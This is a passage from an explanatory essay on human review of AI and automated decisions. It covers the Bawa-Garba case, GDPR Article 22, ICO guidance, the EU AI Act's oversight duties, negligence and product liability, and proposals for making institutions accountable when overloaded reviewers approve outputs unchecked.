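Her failure to get senior help is harder to excuse. She already knew from a quick test that morning that Jack was very unwell, and another consultant in the hospital had offered to help if needed. A phone call would have taken a few minutes. When the consultant in charge arrived at 4:30, she told him about Jack's pneumonia but said Jack was much better. She assumed the consultant would go to see Jack, but he didn't. They disagree about how clearly she described the test results.

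In 2015 a jury convicted her and one of the nurses of manslaughter by gross negligence, which required conduct that was "truly exceptionally bad". Each received a two-year suspended prison sentence. The judge had told the jurors that they might think the hospital was at fault but had to set that aside, and that it wasn't their job to rank the people who had played a part in Jack's death. The jury never saw the hospital's investigation, because the prosecution and the defence had agreed to leave it out. The investigation had identified six root causes and listed 79 actions to reduce the risk of another such death.

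In 2017 a medical tribunal suspended her from medical practice for 12 months, taking into account the staff shortages, the computer failure and other problems at the hospital. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, thought this too lenient and appealed. In January 2018 the High Court struck her off the medical register. It held that the tribunal had used the hospital's failings to treat her as less culpable than the jury had found her.

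In August the Court of Appeal restored the suspension. Burnett and colleagues held that the tribunal could weigh the hospital's failings when choosing a sanction without contradicting the verdict, because the jury had decided her guilt for a past act, while the tribunal had to decide what would protect the public in future. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Bawa-Garba (Appellant) v General Medical Council (Respondent)* (2018), the official summary, notes that she had since corrected the weaknesses in her clinical skills, and that the tribunal thought her no more likely than any other reasonably competent doctor to make such mistakes again.

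A tribunal allowed Dr Bawa-Garba to return to work under conditions from July 2019, according to the General Medical Council's *Dr Bawa-Garba’s appeal*. The conditions ended two years later, according to Dyer's (2021) *Bawa-Garba is free to practise again without restrictions after tribunal ruling*.

Many doctors saw Bawa-Garba as a scapegoat for an underfunded health service, and some tore up their registration certificates outside the regulator's offices. Jack's mother, Nicola Adcock, thinks they misunderstood the case because there were too many errors to call it an honest mistake. She asked how anyone could have faith in a health service that let Bawa-Garba practise again. Her objection is serious, because overload doesn't explain everything that went wrong with Jack's care.

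The hospital also could not claim ignorance. Doctors who had worked in the department told the BBC that staff had raised concerns about staffing before Jack's death, although some had felt unable to speak out. One used to pray before work because she feared that something bad would happen. Andrew Furlong, who became the hospital's medical director in 2016, replied that too few doctors and nurses were coming out of training nationally. That is a fair answer about recruitment, and it puts some of the responsibility on whoever plans the training, but it doesn't explain why the hospital had no consultant in the unit that morning.

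At the trial, the prosecutor had Bawa-Garba list her mistakes, and she referred to the notes she had written after Jack's death to learn from what went wrong. Jonathan Cusack, her supervisor, says the prosecution's use of those reflections has made doctors afraid to admit errors. The same could happen in an office that uses AI. A caseworker who expects punishment for admitting that they approved 110 letters unread will probably keep quiet, and the council will go on believing that someone checks the letters.

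## Laws and proposals that put duties on the institution

Data protection law in the EU and Britain gives people extra protection when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. Clicking "approve" doesn't necessarily make the decision a human one, so a family may still have this protection if a caseworker approved their housing letter without reading it.

### When human involvement counts

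Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The person can then usually ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

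Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a person who approves outputs without reviewing them. European data protection authorities said in guidelines finalised in 2018 that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

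In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the bank's decision had counted, the applicant might never have got an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell them.

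SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, so the ruling applies less clearly to a caseworker who relies on their own employer's software. The rate at which reviewers agree with the software wouldn't settle the question because, as with VioGén, a high rate is compatible with either careful or careless review.

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, but the old ones still govern earlier decisions, including any behind Privacy International's 2025 complaint about IPIC. The Data Protection Act's provisions on *Automated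 individual decision-making* (2018) now apply the same test to the police.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explained the test in draft guidance in March 2026 and was still consulting on it in June. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should

- assess the decision at a point when they can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
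- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should meet these criteria for every decision. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have had no human involvement.

On a day with 200 drafts, the two housing caseworkers release 110 letters unread. By the ICO's test, any refusals among those 110 are solely automated decisions, even though each carries a caseworker's name. The council must tell those families about the decision and let them respond to it, reach a human who can intervene, and contest it. But its records don't distinguish read letters from unread ones, so it doesn't know which families these are. The safest course would be to offer the safeguards to everyone it refuses.

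A button marked "sent without a check" would solve that problem. It would also let the council legally concentrate on the riskiest letters, as long as it treated the rest as automated.

None of the ICO's five criteria mentions time. A caseworker with three seconds for a letter can't take the file into account, but one with three minutes might formally meet every criterion even if a proper check takes longer. The ICO could close this gap in its final guidance by asking organisations to record how long a proper check takes and how long reviewers get.

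The British reform lifted the general ban on automated decisions, which should make organisations less tempted to pretend that a person made them. The temptation remains where decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records, which organisations can use in automated decisions only under stricter conditions. If a family's file mentions a disabled child, the council still has a strong reason to insist that a caseworker made the decision.

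Some organisations seem to overstate human involvement. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey of AI adopters in which 84% said they checked automated outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. The ICO also notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that true automated decision-making is rare. But its own research on recruitment, covered in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, found employers using such labels when there was often no meaningful human involvement. The ICO heard from only about 30 employers, but the government survey relied on organisations to describe their own checking.

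### The EU AI Act and the reviewer's time

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including deciding who gets public benefits. For these uses, it puts duties on both the developer and the institution, which it calls the "deployer". An institution can't escape these duties by adding a reviewer, because the European Commission confirmed in draft guidelines that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). A decision that gets genuine human review can therefore fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR while the software is still high-risk under the AI Act.

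The high-risk list includes tools that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which is VioGén's purpose. But VioGén follows fixed rules, so it may not count as AI under the Act. California's SB 1120 avoids this problem by covering other software as well as AI.

The European Commission's *Article 14* mostly concerns how developers design their systems. It requires them to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers understand the systems' limits, detect malfunctions and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, since the students in Skitka's flight simulator knew their computer aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

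The European Commission's *Article 26* puts the main duty on the institution, which must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The institution must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

Article 26 doesn't specify whether "support" includes enough time. An institution could argue that lawmakers would have listed time if they had meant to include it, and that the article preserves its "freedom to organise its own resources". A reviewer could answer that what support is "necessary" depends on the task, which includes noticing anomalies and interpreting outputs correctly.

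The reviewer has the better argument, because the freedom to organise resources exists "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures". An institution can therefore choose how to provide oversight, but it must provide it. However the council divided the work among its caseworkers, 1,600 minutes of checking would not fit into 720. Still, an inspector who accepted this reading would have no numerical standard to enforce.

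The developer's instructions could specify how long a proper check takes. Institutions must use a high-risk system according to those instructions, so if they specified eight minutes, a council that allowed three would be breaking the rule. The Act requires the instructions to specify the computing resources a system needs, but not the staff time. A developer that sells its product as a way to save time has little reason to volunteer the figure, though a council could demand it before signing a contract.

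Instructions can also expose the reviewer to blame. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that how closely a person followed them will matter if the technology causes harm. An instruction to "verify every output carefully" would make an overloaded caseworker look careless unless it also included how long verification takes.

Some developers may not know enough to write good instructions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines hiring software built on another company's language model. The software's developer may be unable to get the technical details it needs from that company, which makes the software hard for the employer to oversee.

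### What applies now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. Its stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The National Law Review gives the new dates for particular sectors.

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Support the development of staff's AI literacy | Applies now |
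| Articles 14 and 26 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in policing, hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance for older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that national authorities could start enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, once their governments had set them up. Of these duties, they can for now enforce only the literacy duty, which the July regulation weakened. Institutions previously had to aim for a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among staff. They now have to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

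Some institutions may not have to comply with Article 26 even after December 2027. The high-risk rules won't cover a system that was already on the market by then, unless its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the developer first sold that model, so a bank that buys credit-scoring software in 2029 could be exempt if the same model went on sale in November 2027. Frequent updates will probably end the exemption for many products, depending on how authorities interpret "significant". Public authorities can't rely on the exemption beyond August 2030.

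The regulation also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 26, paying particular attention to the needs of small firms and local authorities. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft guidelines of May 2026 covered only which systems are high-risk. The guidelines on Article 26 could state that support includes time and that institutions should calculate their review capacity. If they only repeat that support must be "necessary", each institution will set its own minimum.

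A private company that breaks Article 26 will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so a council or police force might pay nothing.

### Suing the reviewer, the employer or the institution

A fine under the AI Act doesn't compensate the person harmed. A patient whose doctors missed a cancer usually has to sue for negligence, and such a claim can succeed in three ways.

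One way to establish liability is to show that the reviewer was careless. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) sets out the English test. Under *Bolam* (1957), doctors are not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts. Under *Bolitho* (1997), that practice must also have a logical basis. If most radiologists came to approve an AI's all-clear after a brief glance, that habit would help a radiologist's defence, but a judge could still find that it had no logical basis.

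The standard is objective, so a new or exhausted doctor has to meet it too, but judges do consider the circumstances. In a 2018 case about a hospital receptionist who gave a patient with a head injury the wrong waiting time, the UK Supreme Court accepted that the extreme pressure on emergency departments could affect whether someone had been negligent. It still found that the hospital had breached its duty, because giving accurate information would have taken no longer.

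The second way is to claim against the employer under vicarious liability. The patient still has to show that an employee was negligent. If the AI and a careful radiologist both miss a faint tumour, there may be no negligence, and so no vicarious liability. The hospital isn't vicariously liable for the AI, because software isn't an employee. Berz thinks the doctrine fits such tools poorly.

The third way is to show that the hospital itself was negligent in how it ran the service. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1986), judges in the Court of Appeal said that a health authority could be directly liable for failing to provide doctors with enough skill and experience. In *Bull v Devon* (1989), the same court held an authority liable after a woman in labour waited about an hour for a doctor who could deliver her second twin. The baby suffered brain damage. The hospital was spread over two sites and had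 no reliable system for getting a senior doctor to patients in time. One judge remarked that a shortage of money isn't necessarily a defence to a claim that a service was unsafe.

The same reasoning could apply to AI. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that buys an accurate diagnostic system and reduces its doctors to "controllers" of the output. Because reviewing is quicker than a full assessment, the clinic also gives each doctor more patients. The doctors then have so little time that they accept whatever the system suggests. A patient could argue that the clinic was negligent in setting that workload, even if every doctor met the standard expected of someone working under it. A patient could make a similar claim against a hospital that bought a tool without testing whether it worked on the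 hospital's own patients.

To win, the patient would need evidence about caseloads, review times and the AI's past errors, most of which only the hospital has. Berz argues that existing English law lets courts draw conclusions against a party that fails to keep or disclose information under its control. That gives hospitals a reason to keep good records. The AI Act requires institutions to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. A cancer that screening missed may go undetected for two years, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months could be unable to show that anyone had checked the scan.

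Htin proposes a more explicit duty, under which a court would find an institution negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the work around human abilities and training staff for the AI's failures. For example, a hospital would have to run simulations in which its diagnostic AI hallucinated, much as American railway rules require training on the limits of automatic train control. This would give courts something concrete to look for, but institutions might buy the training, file the certificates and leave the workload unchanged. A hospital's training records might then protect it, as Butler Snow's AI policy protected the law firm.

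Negligence claims won't help everyone. English courts have held that a council's duty to house homeless people doesn't in itself give them a right to damages, so a family wrongly refused a home normally has to ask for a review and then appeal.

### Claims against the software's producer

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products that go on the market or into use after that date. It makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. Someone injured by defective software can claim compensation from its producer without proving that the producer was careless. They still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused them harm.

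The directive makes that proof easier. Courts can order a producer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the producer refuses. Htin highlights another presumption, for cases where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to explain how the AI caused the harm. The injured person must also show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The most useful rule for an overloaded reviewer is that a third party's mistake doesn't reduce what the producer owes the injured person. If defective software hides a tumour and a hurried radiologist fails to notice, the patient can recover the full amount from the producer, though national law may let the producer claim some of the money back from the hospital.

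A producer could still argue that its software wasn't defective. No diagnostic tool finds every cancer, and one that misses fewer than radiologists do may be as safe as the public is entitled to expect. The producer could also argue that it sold the tool as an aid for doctors who would check the result. That defence should be weaker if the producer knew that hospitals gave doctors only seconds to check, because courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product.

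The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover a wrongly refused benefit or a lost chance of a home, and it doesn't apply in Britain. It also doesn't make suing an institution that used sound software badly any easier. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring negligence claims involving AI, but withdrew it. Claims about staffing and workload therefore still depend on national law.

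### Requiring evidence that oversight works

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, wants institutions to prove that reviewers can do the job before relying on them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that they mostly depended on people doing things that research suggests people do badly. Such policies may make matters worse by giving officials the confidence to adopt a faulty algorithm.

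Under Green's proposal, a public body would have to explain why an algorithm is appropriate for a decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its elected representatives would then review the explanation and evidence before the body could use the algorithm.

The housing office could gather useful evidence with little extra work. It would need to plant roughly 80 flawed letters to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, the share of errors its caseworkers catch. If these made up 5% of the letters reviewed, the test would involve 1,600 letters and take about 18 working days at 90 a day. Caseworkers would spend only about 11 hours of that time reading the planted letters. A small council could manage this, or several councils using the same software could share the work.

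The result would apply only to the conditions of the test. A catch rate of 80% at 90 letters a day can't be assumed to hold at 200, so the council would have to repeat the test after raising the workload or changing the software. Green's proposal would be much stronger if approval lapsed whenever the daily volume exceeded the level tested.

Requiring evidence before a tool is adopted means that people go without the benefits of a good tool while they wait. Screening programmes that wait for results like those of the MASAI trial will miss some cancers that reading with AI would have found. But without the trial, nobody would have known whether reading with AI was better. For AI-drafted messages to patients, a test like Biro's would cost a health system very little. The level of proof should depend on the possible harm, with a short test for appointment reminders and a much longer one for refusals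 of housing.

### Relying less on individual doctors

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that better oversight by individual doctors can be the main answer. His *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) argues that leaving final responsibility with the physician "poorly reflects the reality" of modern medicine. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises the reasons. Doctors often lack the time and technical knowledge to evaluate AI, and often miss a flawed or biased model even when it comes with explanations.

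One of Price's examples is an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays. It worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise features of that hospital's surroundings. A doctor looking at one X-ray would have had little chance of discovering this, but someone comparing the algorithm's results across several hospitals could have found it easily.

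In the short term, Price wants hospitals to give doctors clear, limited oversight tasks, with training and continuing support. A hospital might ask a doctor to check whether an AI's advice suits the patient, while a technical team looks for bias in the model. In the long term, regulators would test medical AI on the assumption that doctors will supervise it little, and experts would audit random samples of its work. Clinics with few specialists could then use it safely.

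Somebody still has to test the AI locally, and smaller and poorer hospitals often lack the staff for this, as Price recognises. These hospitals would also gain most from AI that needs little supervision. If a regulator approved a pneumonia algorithm using data from large teaching hospitals, a rural hospital might be slow to discover that it failed there. Price's long-term plan therefore needs money for shared testing centres, or a duty on developers to test their products in hospitals like those that will use them.

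Auditing only a sample of an AI's decisions could also change patients' rights. If a British hospital did this for decisions about who gets treatment, the rest would be solely automated under the ICO's test, since spot checks don't count as human involvement. The hospital would need a lawful basis for using health data in this way, and would have to let patients ask for a human decision. That seems right, because patients can ask for a doctor's review if they know there wasn't one, but may not think to if they receive a letter with a doctor's name on it.

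*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an analysis for the medical journal BMJ, argues that relying on doctors to catch errors shifts responsibility for safety away from developers. It describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and thinks a lump is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the AI's result, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor rejects it, they must document and justify the decision and reassure the patient, and they could be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

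As with IPIC, agreeing takes less work than disagreeing, and the mock jurors' verdicts on radiologists suggest that the legal worry is realistic. A hospital could reduce both pressures by accepting a short written reason for disagreeing and promising to defend doctors who give one in good faith.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue persuasively that hospitals can't treat a doctor like this as a guarantee against every AI error, but the example doesn't show that the doctor should have a smaller role. This endocrinologist has examined the patient, formed a view of the image and may well be right. Without the doctor, the patient would have only the AI's assessment that the image is suspicious, and would probably get a needle biopsy.

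### Making the institution pay whoever erred

A more drastic proposal is to make the institution liable for any error in its service, whichever employee or software made it. American scholars and policymakers discussed a version of this for hospitals in the 1990s, called "enterprise liability". The Spanish state compensated Stefany González Escarraman's family on a similar basis, because the court didn't need to find a particular officer negligent. Under this approach, victims don't have to identify who was at fault, and the organisation that chose the software and the workload pays the compensation.

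The incentive works only if people discover errors and claim compensation. In the earlier example, the £4 check saved the council money only if the council bore more than about 57% of the harm. Even if it fully compensated every family that claimed, more than about 57% of the affected families would have to claim. If only 5% did, as Cigna expected with appeals, the council would have to pay about £5,700 for each £500 of harm before the check was worth its cost. Compulsory audits, with compensation for the people harmed by the errors they uncover, would be a fairer way to make the council bear enough of the harm than paying a few claimants more than ten times their loss.

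An understaffed public body might also pay damages out of its budget for reviewers, leaving less time for checks. Liability insurance would spread the cost but not remove it. For a council or public hospital, a duty to limit the volume of AI outputs may do more good than higher damages after an error. An insurer that profits from refusing claims has weaker grounds for objecting to damages.

Making the institution liable could slow the adoption of useful tools if the rule applied only to AI. A hospital that had to pay for every missed cancer when it used AI, but only for negligent misses when it didn't, might avoid AI even if AI missed fewer cancers. The rule should therefore be the same with or without AI, and should require an actual error, since some missed cancers are probably impossible to see on the scan.

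Reviewers may also be held personally responsible even if the institution pays compensation. Htin recalls that after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company settled with the family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Similarly, doctors could still have to face their regulator alone even if their hospital paid every claim.

Reviewers who sign without looking would still face professional discipline under this proposal, though some people fear that reviewers would become careless if they no longer had to pay damages. Most employed doctors already rarely pay damages themselves. Lawyers can lose their licence as well as their money over fake citations, and the proposal does not require that to change.

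A better objection is that making hospitals pay for every error could harm the care of individual patients. A hospital in that position will want rules that are easy to defend, such as "follow the AI unless a manager approves an exception." Giorgetti and colleagues value human oversight partly because doctors can fit a decision to a patient's preferences and values, which AI systems often overlook. Doctors may also know things that aren't in the record. In the Dartmouth example, the doctor who asked a woman with nausea whether she could be pregnant might not have asked if departing from the AI's draft had required permission.

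Berz proposes a way to protect that kind of judgment. Doctors would have a duty to use or rely on an AI tool only if their institution had validated it and they had enough information to judge its advice for the particular patient. Outperforming doctors on average wouldn't create a duty to obey the tool, because it could still make serious errors for some groups of patients. Berz still wants the doctor to be the legally accountable decision-maker, which Price considers unrealistic. Their disagreement matters less when the doctor has the time and information to make a real decision. If the hospital has provided neither, Berz's conditions for relying on the tool aren't met, and the hospital shouldn't have doctors rely on it.
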